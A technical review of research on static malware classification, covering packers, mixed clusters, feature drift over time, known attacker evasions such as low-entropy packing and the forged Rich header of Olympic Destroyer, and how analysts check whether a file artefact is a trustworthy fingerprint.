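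The weak point is how packing was measured. Dambra and colleagues used tools that recognise known packers, including Detect It Easy, and found packing in 22% of samples, which they call a lower bound. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked such tools against files they had unpacked. Detect It Easy named the right packer for 48.0% of these files and for 40.4% of a separate test set. When a tool misses a packer, a packed file is counted as unpacked, and such errors usually weaken a correlation. Dambra and colleagues concede that some of the families their classifiers found hardest may use custom packers that the tools missed.

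They also calculated how much each feature group contributed to the decisions, separately for packed and unpacked files. The table gives the contributions of four of the eight groups, as percentages of the total.

| Features | Detection, packed | Detection, unpacked | Family, packed | Family, unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 62.2 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 38.6 |
| Instruction sequences | 8.3 | 22.7 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
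| Sections | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Headers | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In packed files, section features, which include sizes, carried more weight for detection but slightly less for family classification. The larger change was a shift in weight from instructions to byte sequences. Dambra and colleagues think these sequences work like signatures, taken from headers, data and other parts that packing doesn't change. Some packers also use weak encryption with a fixed key, which turns one distinctive run of bytes into another.

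Signatures of known malware should be less useful for new families. Dambra and colleagues tested the detector on 18,000 samples from 1,500 families absent from the training data. Its accuracy was 0.957 in cross-validation and 0.815 on the new families. The new files were all malicious, so 0.815 is the share detected, and the comparable figure from cross-validation is 0.967, averaged over types of malware. By that measure, the detector went from missing about one malicious file in 30 to missing nearly one in five. A detector that used behaviour recorded in a sandbox fell much less, from 0.920 to 0.898.

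### Why both studies can be right

Aghakhani and colleagues changed the packers between training and testing. Dambra and colleagues split their collection at random, so both parts contained the same packers in about the same proportions. The two studies agree under matching conditions, since Aghakhani and colleagues also found that classifiers handle packed files well when the packers appeared in training.

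Dambra and colleagues' classifiers could have relied on the packer despite the near-zero correlation. If one family always uses a packer that no other family uses, a classifier can identify that family from the packer alone, so packing raises accuracy for that family. The packer does not help distinguish families that share UPX, and compression removes some of the features that would, so packing lowers accuracy for those families. These effects could offset each other and leave the correlation across all 670 families close to zero.

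The closest Dambra and colleagues came to leaving out a packer was their test on new families, where performance fell. The test cannot show how much of the fall was due to packers, because a new family brings new code, a new author and perhaps a new packer all at once. Measuring the packers' share would require testing known families in unfamiliar packers and new families in familiar ones. Aghakhani and colleagues had the files for such a comparison but studied only detection.

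The results from Dambra and colleagues are encouraging for someone sorting this month's samples into known families, but a company that sells a detector has more reason to worry about the withheld packers. Neither study traced which files share an individual value, such as a particular size or import hash. The useful evidence for that is the mixed cluster, a group of samples that share a value but belong to different families.

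### What unrelated families have in common

In *Family Ties*, Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues (2025) examined mixed clusters in 79,993 samples with 1,177 family names. They combined Dambra and colleagues' 67,000 samples with the MOTIF collection and an older one called Malicia. They clustered all the samples eleven times, using a single feature each time. For most features, files with the same value formed a cluster, but for the two similarity hashes, TLSH and ssdeep, close values were enough.

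Precision here is the share of files that belong to the most common family in their cluster. Recall is the share of files that fall in the cluster that contains the most files from their family. The last column gives precision after the researchers moved each file that seemed to come from a packer, installer or similar tool into a cluster of its own.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | Precision with tool-built files set aside |
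|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file without signature and overlay | 0.997 | 0.026 | 1.000 |
| Signing certificate | 0.994 | 0.040 | 0.999 |
| Name on the certificate | 0.991 | 0.050 | 0.998 |
| ssdeep | 0.967 | 0.172 | 0.991 |
| peHash | 0.963 | 0.230 | 0.988 |
| TLSH | 0.959 | 0.174 | 0.987 |
| vhash, VirusTotal's own structural hash | 0.939 | 0.183 | 0.982 |
| Icon, identical | 0.888 | 0.186 | 0.963 |
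| Rich header | 0.887 | 0.211 | 0.959 |
| Import hash | 0.873 | 0.321 | 0.976 |
| Icon, similar in appearance | 0.856 | 0.203 | 0.949 |

The import hash links more of each family than any other feature but makes many more mistakes than peHash. These precisions are somewhat inflated, because a file alone in its cluster always counts as correct, and peHash left 25,342 files in single-file clusters. Without such files, precision is 0.946 for peHash and 0.838 for the import hash. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues had measured 0.998 for peHash on MOTIF, a collection less than a twentieth of the size.

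To find out why clusters were mixed, Vitale and colleagues checked every file for signs of packers, installers, self-extracting archives and tools that turn a script into a program. They also checked whether files had been cut short during collection and whether they were identical apart from the overlay. If all files in a mixed cluster shared a sign, they recorded it as a possible cause.

| Possible cause | peHash | Import hash | Rich header |
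|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | 92 | 234 | 93 |
| Script converter | 38 | 35 | 5 |
| Self-extracting archive | 36 | 44 | 39 |
| Installer | 35 | 22 | 16 |
| Identical apart from the overlay | 38 | 19 | 9 |
| File cut short | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| None identified | 172 | 434 | 492 |
| All mixed clusters | 418 | 790 | 656 |

Self-extracting archives are the clearest example of a tool determining every section size. To make one with 7-Zip, a user joins a ready-made program called 7zS.sfx, a short text file of settings and the compressed archive end to end. Windows treats the settings and the archive as an overlay, so all the sections and their sizes, along with the imports and Rich header, come from 7-Zip. Vitale and colleagues found that, without the overlay, samples from 12 families were identical to this program. VirusTotal already had the program itself, and one of 69 products flagged it as malicious.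 An equivalent file from WinRAR linked six families.

Installers and script converters also put their own program in front of somebody else's content. The largest ssdeep cluster held 310 files from five families, all made with the installer builder Inno Setup. Another held 173 files from 19 families, all made from AutoIt scripts. Three of those families, autinject, autoitinject and aitinject, account for 128 of the files, and their names seem to describe a technique more than separate code bases.

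Packers affect the import hash most because they leave files with short import lists. In the Themida cluster, the list had two entries. Four of the ten largest import-hash clusters had one to four imports and contained files from several packers, so a match on such a short list does not even identify the packer.

Some clusters appeared to mix families only because the labels were wrong. Hashing each file without its signature and overlay produced only seven mixed clusters, and the files within each had the same code and data, so they could not have come from different families. In four of the seven, the labels used several names for one family, as the developers of the labelling software agreed. The other three resulted from three mislabelled samples. Wrong labels also explain the second-largest ssdeep cluster. The true precision of every feature is therefore probably a little higher than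 the table shows.

### Correlations and unexplained clusters

Vitale and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations, not causes, and some of their own results illustrate this. Wrong labels had produced seven clusters, and the automatic check had assigned five of them to a packer, an archive tool or an installer. In 13 mixed certificate clusters, every file came from the same installer tool, although an installer has no effect on who signs a file. The researchers suggest that unwanted commercial software is more likely than other malware both to come in an installer and to be signed.

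Better evidence comes from setting the tool-built files aside, each in a group of its own. Part of the gain in precision is automatic, because a file on its own cannot be grouped with the wrong files. The files set aside made up 45% of the total, and setting aside that many at random would have removed about half of the errors. Setting aside the tool-built files removed about two-thirds of the errors for peHash and four-fifths for the import hash. Tool-built files therefore cause more than their share of errors, especially for the import hash.

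For 172 of peHash's 418 mixed clusters, or 41%, the researchers identified no cause. One possible reason is that a cause counted only if it applied to every file, so a single exception in a cluster of 100 was enough to leave it unexplained. Another is that the detection tools miss packers. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that the two tools used in *Family Ties*, Detect It Easy and PackGenome, did worse on three packers missing from their signature databases. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, different tools identified one file's packer as UPX, ASPack and tElock, but unpacking showed that it was Themida.

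Shared compilers and build environments are another possible cause. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the clustering study, lists them as sources of misleading similarity. The checks for causes did not cover them, which may be why three-quarters of the mixed Rich-header clusters have no explanation.

A cluster that mixes malware families can also be correct if the analyst is tracking an operator. One operator may distribute two families through a private packer, so that files from both share a value and belong together, but scoring by family label treats this as an error. If the packer is a service with many criminal customers, such as HeartCrypt, the same pattern may link files from unrelated customers. Family labels cannot distinguish these cases, so the precision figures do not show how well the features would identify campaigns.

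### Tracing one value to its source

The most direct way to test a value is to repeat the lab dataset's method on a small scale. An analyst who has the packer can run an unrelated harmless program through it and check whether the value reappears. In the constructed example, a program of a different length would change the size of the payload section but not the size of the section with the restoring code, so the analyst would know that only the payload section's size belongs to the malware. This test does not work for private packers, because criminals do not share them.

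Another way to identify a file's packer is to try unpacking the file. If an unpacker written for one packer succeeds, that is good evidence that that packer made the file. Zhong and colleagues used 81 unpackers in this way to check the identification tools. They then turned the conditions that unpackers test for into rules that identify a packer without running the file. Combined with signatures pooled from existing tools, the rules identified the right packer for 89.6% of packed files in the separate test set, compared with 31% to 64% for the original tools. Once the files are unpacked, if all those with a certain section size contain the same payload, the size marks the malware, and if they contain unrelated payloads, it marks a tool or the person using it.

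Knowing the tool also changes the comparison that gives a value its weight. The raw size in the constructed example was about 4,275 times as common in the campaign as among the 9,000 other files. Suppose that 40 of those files came from the same packer and that both of the accidental matches were among them. Compared with other customers of that packer, the campaign is only

0.95 / (2 / 40) = 19

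times as likely to have the value, which is still useful evidence. Now suppose that the analyst had chosen the section with the restoring code, whose size is the same in all 40 files and in the whole campaign. Against the full 9,000, that size looks 225 times as common in the campaign. Against the packer's other customers the ratio is 1, and the match is no evidence at all of who sent the file.

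## How long the value holds once attackers can change it

Even a value specific to one operator, rather than to a shared tool, identifies new files only until the operator changes it. The second dispute is about how long that usually takes. Analysts who use fingerprints note that many attackers keep the same build for months, while critics reply that an attacker can change it in minutes. Both are right about some cases, because a value can stop working for three reasons.

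An operator may rebuild the malware for ordinary reasons, such as fixing a bug or updating a compiler, and unintentionally change its sizes, as with the rebuilt payload in the constructed example. An operator may also vary every copy on purpose so that no two have the same hash. Most operators who do this need only some bytes to differ, so a size or an import list can stay the same. An operator who learns that defenders check a particular property may also change that property.

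A rebuild ends a value's usefulness suddenly, at a time unrelated to the defenders' actions. If the operator deliberately varies the value between copies, an analyst can often discover this early by comparing a few of them. An operator can change the value in response to a rule only after finding out about the rule, so the same value may last longer in a private rule than in a published one.

There is little direct evidence on how ordinary rebuilding affects these values. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites 2012 work by Singh and others that separated changes to the malware's own code from changes in the compilers and libraries around it. Singh's group found no significant drift within families, but it studied few families and only static features. In Seligman's report on the Sliver operation,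 a rebuild changed the loader's size while one payload size lasted two years, so a single operator's values can last for very different lengths of time.

### What varies within a family

*The Polymorphism Maze* is the broadest study of which parts of a file vary. Vitale and colleagues compared at most 100 samples per family and found no shared component in 454 of 743 families. They counted a component as shared only if it was byte-for-byte identical in at least 75% of the sample pairs.

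| Component | Families in which it differs |
|---|---|
| Optional header | 87.8% |
| Section table | 86.4% |
| Section where execution starts | 85.7% |
| Resource section | 84.1% |
| COFF header | 83.7% |
| DOS header | 70.5% |
| Rich header | 66.5% |
| Overlay | 66.4% |

The figures for the Rich header and the overlay are lower partly because many files have neither.

The 86.4% figure for the section table does not necessarily defeat rules based on section sizes, because the table can change while the sizes stay the same. Each section has a 40-byte entry in the table, and its raw size takes up only four of those bytes. The rest hold the name, the virtual size, the positions in the file and in memory, and various flags. A single different byte in one entry makes the whole table differ. In lebreat, the family that randomises its section names, the table differs from copy to copy while every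 size stays the same. Abuadbba and colleagues found a similar pattern in spyware whose section names and virtual sizes varied while the contents did not.

A family is also much broader than a campaign. Most of the samples come from Dambra and colleagues' collection, and several operators may have built the 100 files of one family. Suppose that 50 of them come from one build and 50 from another, and that the section table never changes within a build. Only 2,450 of the 4,950 possible pairs (49.5%) then match, so the family counts as one whose table differs. With two builds, the larger would need to contain at least 86 of the 100 files for the family to reach the threshold. A family could therefore consist of two campaigns with constant section sizes and still be among the 86.4%.

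The result also depends on how strictly components are compared. When Vitale and colleagues compared them with TLSH, a similarity hash, only about 20 families had nothing in common. They rejected this measure because it rated small headers as similar even when important fields differed. An exact comparison suits a rule that looks for an exact value, but it also counts trivial edits as differences.

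Some of these edits are very small. The family bebloh changes only the version fields in the optional header. Four families change only the order of the names in their resources, and another changes only a 32-character string that is probably an identifier. Each of these changes produces a new hash but would leave every section's raw size unchanged. Switching packers, by contrast, usually changes most of the layout. Eight families used at least 15 different off-the-shelf packers each, and the number of packers in a family correlated at 0.42 with the number of components that differed.

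Some values vary without the malware author choosing to change them. In 16 of the 20 file-infecting virus families that Vitale and colleagues identified, the infected program ends up in the overlay, so the overlay differs from one infected program to the next. Two others, expiro and wlksm, extend one of the infected program's sections, so that section's size also depends on the program.

Vitale and colleagues conclude that a single cause explains the variation in only 95 families (12.8%). They also count 95 families in which one to three components differ, so they seem to have treated those families as having one cause. Their table lists only 49 families in which exactly one component differs, and in 37 of those it is the overlay. By either count, the files of most families differ in several places, so a method that corrects for one kind of change will help with few of them. The study does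 not order the samples by date, so it shows how much a family varies but not how long any value lasts.

### The criticism of peHash

In 2012, Jacob, Milani Comparetti and colleagues objected in *A static, packer-agnostic filter to detect similar malware samples* that peHash relies on "ephemeral features", such as the number and size of the sections, and argued that an attacker could trivially confuse the hash. They made the point in their introduction and did not test it. They are plainly right about an attacker who tries, since adding one section changes the whole peHash. The objection applies less to attackers who do not know that anyone is using peHash, or do not care.

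Their alternative compares the packed code itself. They had taken apart popular packers and found that most used standard compression and very simple encryption, which leave statistical traces of the original program. Their method counts how often each pair of adjacent bytes occurs in the code section, moving forward one bit at a time because compressed symbols often do not begin at the start of a byte. It then sorts the frequencies from highest to lowest. Simple encryption mostly replaces each pair with another, so the sorted list stays nearly the same. Two files with similar lists probably contain similar programs. On 795,000 samples, the method reduced the number that needed full analysis by a factor of three to five.

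This measure also depends on the attackers' habits. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that it fails on strong ciphers such as AES, and they left out packers that translate a program into their own instruction set. In the constructed example, the payload is encrypted with AES, so the byte pairs would carry no information about it. The supposedly ephemeral raw size, however, stays constant until the rebuild. Which feature lasts longer depends on what the attacker changes, so a property tied to the code is not always the safer choice.

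### Entropy checks and size limits

Entropy is the best-documented case of a rule that attackers learned about. Early studies classified a program as packed from its average entropy. Later studies calculated entropy for each section or over a sliding window, and one reported 99% accuracy from section entropy alone. In 2010, researchers discussed how malware authors might use other encodings to keep entropy low, but had no evidence that any did. In 2012, other researchers found that samples of Zeus, a family known for stealing banking details, padded their encrypted data with repeated bytes. Mantovani and colleagues, who recount this history, were the first to measure how common such methods had become.

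In one collection of low-entropy files from 2013 to 2019, nearly a third were packed. Another 11.6% kept high-entropy data in parts of the file that the checks did not read. Among 476 files from targeted espionage campaigns, 15% used low-entropy packing.

Not all of this was a response to entropy checks. Only 8.0% of the packed files used padding, which has little purpose other than lowering the entropy. Another 76.7% used XOR with a short key, which barely raises the entropy and is also the easiest method to write. Some of the packers' writers were probably avoiding the checks, while others may have just chosen the simplest encryption. Because Mantovani and colleagues looked only at low-entropy files, their figures do not give the share of all malware that evades the threshold. Several popular tools still used a threshold of 7.0 in 2020, eight years after the discovery about Zeus, and the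 check still catches packers whose writers have not adapted.

Padding also creates new artefacts that a classifier can measure, because it makes the section longer and one byte value unusually common. If the packer adds the same amount of padding to every copy, the raw size is again constant across the campaign. Attackers who change one value to evade a rule can therefore leave another identifying value intact or create a new one.

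Attackers have responded similarly to limits on file size. Some antivirus products skip files above a certain size because scanning them takes time and memory. Trellix's *SuperSize Me* describes a 2023 spike in emails with small archives that unpack into enormous files. In one case, a 77.6 KB archive contained a 664 MB program. The extra data consists mostly of repeated bytes, which compress to almost nothing. Trellix demonstrated this with two small programs, each with a dummy section of about 10 MB, one filled with random bytes and the other with a repeated byte. Only the second shrank to a small archive.

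The real samples that Trellix describes were enlarged with resources or an overlay, not a dummy section. One had more than 185 MB of resources, much of it in blank white images, and still ran after Trellix removed them. Another was a program of about 100 KB followed by more than 1 GB of overlay. An overlay increases the file's total size but not the raw size of any section, so a rule based on a payload section's size would still match if the scanner opened the file. The overlay would, however, change the EMBER2024 features that divide each section's size by the file's size. EMBER2024 cannot be used to measure this effect on the largest files, because Joyce and colleagues excluded everything over 100 MB.

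### The forged Rich header of Olympic Destroyer

Attackers can also copy a value from somebody else, which leads defenders to link unrelated files rather than miss related ones. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its wiper, the component that destroys files, had exactly the same Rich header as earlier samples from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Kaspersky found this fingerprint in no other file in its database. Parts of the code that deleted files also resembled Lazarus's.

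Kaspersky explained on Securelist how it exposed the forgery. The header described a small C++ program built with Visual Studio 6, a version from the late 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows library newer than Visual Studio 6, and its startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky then reconstructed the wiper's source code from the file, built it with Visual Studio 2010 and compared the resulting header with the forged one.

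| | Header in the wiper | Header after the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Main compiler | Visual Studio 6 | Visual Studio 2010 |
| Compiled C files | 11 | 58 |
| Compiled C++ files | 3 | 14 |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the Rich header from a Lazarus sample. Another copy of the wiper supported this, because its Rich header seemed genuine. According to its timestamp, that copy was compiled about an hour and 40 minutes after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels began, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

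The case shows a limit on how much any rare value can prove. Suppose that the match is certain if Lazarus made the file. Then its likelihood ratio is

1 / (c + f)

where c is the chance that an unrelated file has the same header by coincidence and f is the chance that another attacker copied it. A search of a large database can show that c is tiny, perhaps one in a million. If f is one in a hundred, however, the ratio is about 100 and not a million, and no amount of further searching will raise it. The value of f depends on how easily an attacker can copy the trace, how widely known it is that analysts use it, and whether anyone would gain by blaming the group in question. An attack on the Olympics scores high on the last of these, while for an ordinary criminal campaign f may be close to zero.

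Kaspersky's accounts differ slightly on how close it came to wrongly blaming Lazarus. Kaspersky reported that the match and other similarities had led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, but on Securelist the researchers wrote that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning. They decided the question by comparing the header with the code around it. The forgers had faked the header but left other traces that contradicted it, so Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, was too pessimistic about this case when he told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018).

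### Testing on files from the future

Researchers can measure decay only if they train on older files and test on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) explains that cross-validation mixes files from all periods, so the training set usually contains a few samples of every malware family in the test set. In real use, a detector meets families that did not exist when training ended.

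They demonstrated the effect with two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN uses features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls system functions. The table lists F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

| How the apps were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
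|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, all periods mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row corresponds to real use. The third row is also misleading, because the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if the malicious apps all predate a new system function, using that function becomes a sign of a harmless app.

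A high share of malware in the test data can hide the decay. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of both the training and the test apps malicious, the same time-ordered test gave an F1 score of 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. Flagging every app as malware would score 0.95 on such data, so these results are almost no evidence that the classifiers still work.

To summarise decay in one number, they proposed the area under time. With N test periods and a score f(k) in period k, it is

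AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. It equals 1 for a classifier that stays perfect. A fingerprint shows what the number leaves out. Suppose that the size rule from the constructed example has an F1 score of 0.97 for three months, and that the rebuild then reduces it to zero for the other nine months of the year. Its AUT is 0.22, the same as for a classifier that scores a poor 0.22 every month. An investigator of the first three months would much rather have the size rule.

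The detectors and apps are old, and the figures are for Android, so they don't show how quickly a Windows classifier fails today. In an extended version, also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps over five years and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where they reported less pronounced drift.

### EMBER2024 over time

The EMBER2024 results are consistent with this. All its test files appeared between one and twelve weeks after the training period, yet a detector trained on all file types reached a ROC AUC of 0.9969, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Joyce and colleagues infer that their features resist drift over short periods.

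Two features of the dataset make the test easier than it sounds. About a third of the malicious files belong to only twelve families, so most files in the test period resemble files from training. The near-duplicate filter compared files only within the same week, so a file from the last week of training can have a close copy in the first week of testing.

They also ran two harder tests, each with the 303,000 harmless test files. The first used 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. The second used a challenge set of 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged after a month or more. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is higher when a classifier finds more malware with fewer false alarms.

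| Malicious files in the test | Share of the test that is malicious | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 50% | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from training | 0.9% | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.5722 |

Precision falls when malware is rare, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. Part of the drop for new families comes from this rather than from their novelty. The challenge set is more clearly difficult, because its score is far lower than in the test of new families even though malware is more than twice as common. Its ROC AUC, which does not depend on the share of malware, is 0.9542, so the detector ranks a malicious file below a harmless one about 15 times as often as in the ordinary test.

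The challenge set comes from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data, so it measures evasion rather than age. A malicious file can be hard to recognise as soon as the detector is trained. The comparison suggests that fingerprints lose less value on average over a few weeks than they do against an attacker who has managed to get past existing detectors.

Older EMBER data show a steeper decline. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) arranged 1.5 million files from the 2017 and 2018 releases by month. A detector trained only on the first month found 56.6% of later malware on average, with false alarms on 1% of harmless files. When they retrained it every month on all the new files, it found 86.7%. The gap exaggerates the effect of age, because the retrained detector also had far more data and the files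 in the two releases were selected differently.

When analysts labelled only the tenth of each month's files that the detector was least certain about, recall after retraining was still 85.5%. A classifier that depends on exact sizes can keep up in the same way, by learning each new size after a rebuild, but it cannot recognise the new size until the next round of labels.

### Which features last longest

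Minnei and colleagues also measured how stable the features were. For each feature they tested whether malicious files tend to have higher or lower values than harmless ones, and recorded +1 for higher, −1 for lower and 0 for no significant difference. With a for the training data, b for the next month's data and d features, the stability score is

β = (1/d) × Σ (a·b − [exactly one of a and b is 0])

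where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature that keeps its direction adds one, and a feature that reverses, loses or gains a direction subtracts one. On EMBER, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with the detector's F1 score, so months with less stable features were usually months with worse detection.

However, the score would not show that an exact value had stopped working. In the constructed example, the campaign's payload section is larger than two-thirds of the comparable sections in other files. After the rebuild, it is 2,048 bytes larger and still above about two-thirds of them. The feature keeps its direction and counts as stable, even though the rule for a size of exactly 183,296 bytes no longer matches.

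*McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware, measures how much each feature's distribution changes from year to year within a family, then averages the changes by kind of feature. Across 20 large families, records of what the apps did when they ran changed least. Static features were also very stable, and features based on graphs changed most. Averaging could make a kind with thousands of rarely used features look more stable than it is, because most of those features stay at zero every year whatever the attackers do. The ranking may also not hold for Windows malware, where packers and section layouts play a much larger part.

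Kalný and colleagues come closest to an answer for Windows, using the six largest families in EMBER2024. They trained small decision trees to separate each family from harmless files in one two-month period and tested them on the next. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four families but fell to 60% for wacatac in the middle of the year. Antivirus products use that name for many loosely related files, so the label may be less stable than any one piece of malware. One of the four steady families was expiro, the virus that extends other programs' sections. Its section sizes must vary with every host, but regularly retrained trees still recognised it by other features.

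Ten of the 2,568 features were enough to reach this accuracy. Four described section flags, two the entropy of blocks of bytes, two the imported libraries, one the entropy of a section and one an error in reading the file. None was a size. Kalný and colleagues seem to have chosen the ten once for the whole period, which would favour features that stay predictive. They also ranked the features one at a time, which can undervalue a number that matters only at one exact value.

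None of these studies ranks Windows features by how quickly they decay. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes a system that would compare each week's features with those from an earlier reference period and raise an alarm when they differ too much, but so far it presents only a design, without results. To measure how long a section size lasts, researchers would have to record when each size first and last appears within a campaign. EMBER2024 has the dates but no campaign labels.

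## How analysts test whether an artefact can be trusted

An analyst who finds that a classifier depends on a section size of 183,296 has no records of how long section sizes last, and has to judge from the files at hand whether to trust it. Several checks help, and the easiest come first. The size passes some and fails others, and which failures matter depends on whether the analyst wants to follow one campaign or detect malware in general.

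### Finding the bytes and the process that fixes them

A classifier's feature is only a position in a list of numbers, so the analyst first has to find what it measures in real files. For 183,296, that means checking the section table, where bytes 17 to 20 of each section's entry hold the raw size with the lowest byte first. A hex editor displays this size as 00 CC 02 00. Because EMBER sometimes merges the sizes of two sections, the analyst has to open the files to confirm that one section has this size and to learn which one. If the two unrelated files in the constructed example have it in .text and .rsrc, a rule that also specifies the payload section's position would exclude them both.

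Mohammed and Zhang list the highest section entropy in a file, which was among the leading features in two runs on their first mixture, as present in all 8,792 files. That count is useless because every file has a highest section entropy. The analyst has to count the files on each side of the classifier's threshold instead.

The next step is to propose a testable explanation of what process fixes the value. In the constructed example, the explanation is that every copy carries the same payload, padded and rounded, so every copy should decrypt to a payload of the same length. An analyst who can extract the keys can check this on a dozen copies. If the payloads differ in length, something else must fix the size. It could be a packer that pads every payload to a set length, in which case the value is a property of the packer.

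Another feature from Mohammed and Zhang's experiments can be explained this way. It appears to record whether a program is allowed to write to the section where it starts executing. In one run on their third mixture, 36% of the packed malware had this property, compared with 8% of the packed harmless files and two of the 2,637 unpacked ones. A packer's restoring code often needs a section it can both write to and run, so the feature probably marks certain packers and would be weak evidence about what the packed program does.

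### Counting the value in unrelated files

A value that looks rare in a small collection may be common elsewhere. If it does not occur in n unrelated files, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. If one file in 10,000 belongs to the campaign and the analyst wants 90% of the flagged files to be from it, the rule can make only one false match in about 95,000 files. To confirm a rate that low, the analyst needs about 285,000 unrelated files without a match.

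The section size alone would probably fail this test. At the constructed example's rate of two in 9,000, it would match about 67 of the 303,000 harmless test files in EMBER2024. The analyst should also count matches in unrelated malware separately, since files from the packer's other customers will mostly be there.

Expert intuition is a poor substitute for counting how often an artefact appears in harmless files. In *Trident*, the language model Gemini 3 Pro labelled a harmless program as malware partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on this behaviour matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files (2.3%).

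The same project also shows that rules can pass a check on harmless files and still raise false alarms later. The model wrote 13,998 rules from records of what malware did in a sandbox. The researchers kept 8,648 of them, none of which matched a harmless file in the checking data. On files from later months, these rules together flagged 1.6% of harmless files. Even if the check used all 7,006 harmless files, a rule that matched none of them could still match 0.04% of harmless files in general, and these false alarms add up across thousands of rules.

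### Holding out builds, packers and families

Random splits hide the effect of a rebuild, so analysts hold out whole groups. The size rule fails when they hold out a build. To hold out the packer, they can run the payload through a different one. The size stays at 183,296 bytes if the new packer uses a stream cipher, and falls to 110,080 bytes if it compresses the payload before encrypting it with AES. When they hold out the family, the rule matches almost nothing, so it can't serve as a general detector, but this doesn't matter for tracking the campaign.

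Public collections often lack the reliable dates needed for a time-ordered test. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, split the data by family instead. They took 184 families with 10,000 samples each, trained MalConv on one family at a time and harmless files, and measured how much of every other family it detected. Using these detection rates, they chose ten training families and ten test families for each new split. In an easy split, MalConv trained on any one of the training families had detected about 90% of each test family. The figure was about 50% for a medium split and 25% for a hard one.

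| Split | Boosted trees (XGBoost) with EMBER features | Byte n-grams | MalConv | MalConv GCT, a later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64% | 94.87% | 91.14% | 93.29% |
| Easy | 99.08% | 79.48% | 85.88% | 83.43% |
| Medium | 90.80% | 66.06% | 63.81% | 61.51% |
| Hard | 72.80% | 58.52% | 44.73% | 33.49% |

The hard splits are meant to be difficult, so scores on them do not predict performance on ordinary new malware. Patel and colleagues call the figures accuracy, but some are below 50%, which is what guessing would score if the test sets have equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, as they seem to. Those lower figures may be the share of malware detected.

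In a side experiment, Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the ten families that had generalised worst. It then detected nearly all new samples of those ten families but almost nothing from the other 174, because it had learned to recognise particular families and classified almost everything else as harmless. A decision tree that isolates a section size of 183,296 bytes recognises one build in the same way.

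In the *Trident* experiments, a hold-out also separated failures on new malware families from failures on known families that had changed. One month after training, a boosted-tree detector using static features missed 3.6% of malware from known families and 50.3% from new ones. Eleven months later, it missed 15.3% from the known families. The behaviour rules, with a language model deciding doubtful cases, missed 5.4% of malware from known families and 24.1% from new ones in the first month, and 3.4% and 16.8% in the last. The files date from 2019 and 2020, years before the end of the language model's training, so its training data may have included information about these families.

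Tools that write rules automatically also need this kind of test. *AutoPYara* (2026) generates YARA rules for clusters of similar files and tests them on the files left out of training. Detection falls as the training share shrinks from 75% to 25%, while matches on harmless files and other clusters stay low. However, the split within each cluster is random, so the results do not show whether the rules would match the next build.

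### Removing or altering the feature

If an analyst changes the section size in some test files and the classifier no longer recognises them, it was using the size or something that changed with it. If the analyst instead removes the size from all the data and retrains the classifier with no loss of accuracy, the classifier doesn't need it. In Arp and colleagues' experiment with programmers' templates, removing the templates reduced accuracy a lot before retraining but only a little after it.

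To test whether a classifier relies on section size, analysts can add 2,048 bytes to the payload section of real files, correct the headers and extract all the features again. Editing only the size in the feature vector is not enough, because the vector would then describe an impossible file, in which the section has grown but the file has not. Analysts can also retrain the classifier without the raw size, but the trees may then use the virtual size or the length of the whole file instead. A small drop in performance would therefore not show that the original classifier did not use the size.

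The analyst should also compare the classifier with a trivial one that uses only size. In the constructed example, a single size comparison finds 95% of the campaign with a precision of 99.8%. If a classifier with 2,381 features does no better, its score is not evidence that it learned anything besides size.

### Four ways of turning malware into images

Cardeira (2026), in *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combined several of these tests. Some classifiers convert a file into a picture and use a neural network designed for images. Cardeira compared four kinds of picture:

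- In a greyscale image, each byte becomes one pixel.
- In a colour image, three bytes become one pixel.
- A transition plot is a grid of 256 by 256 cells that records how often each byte value follows each other one.
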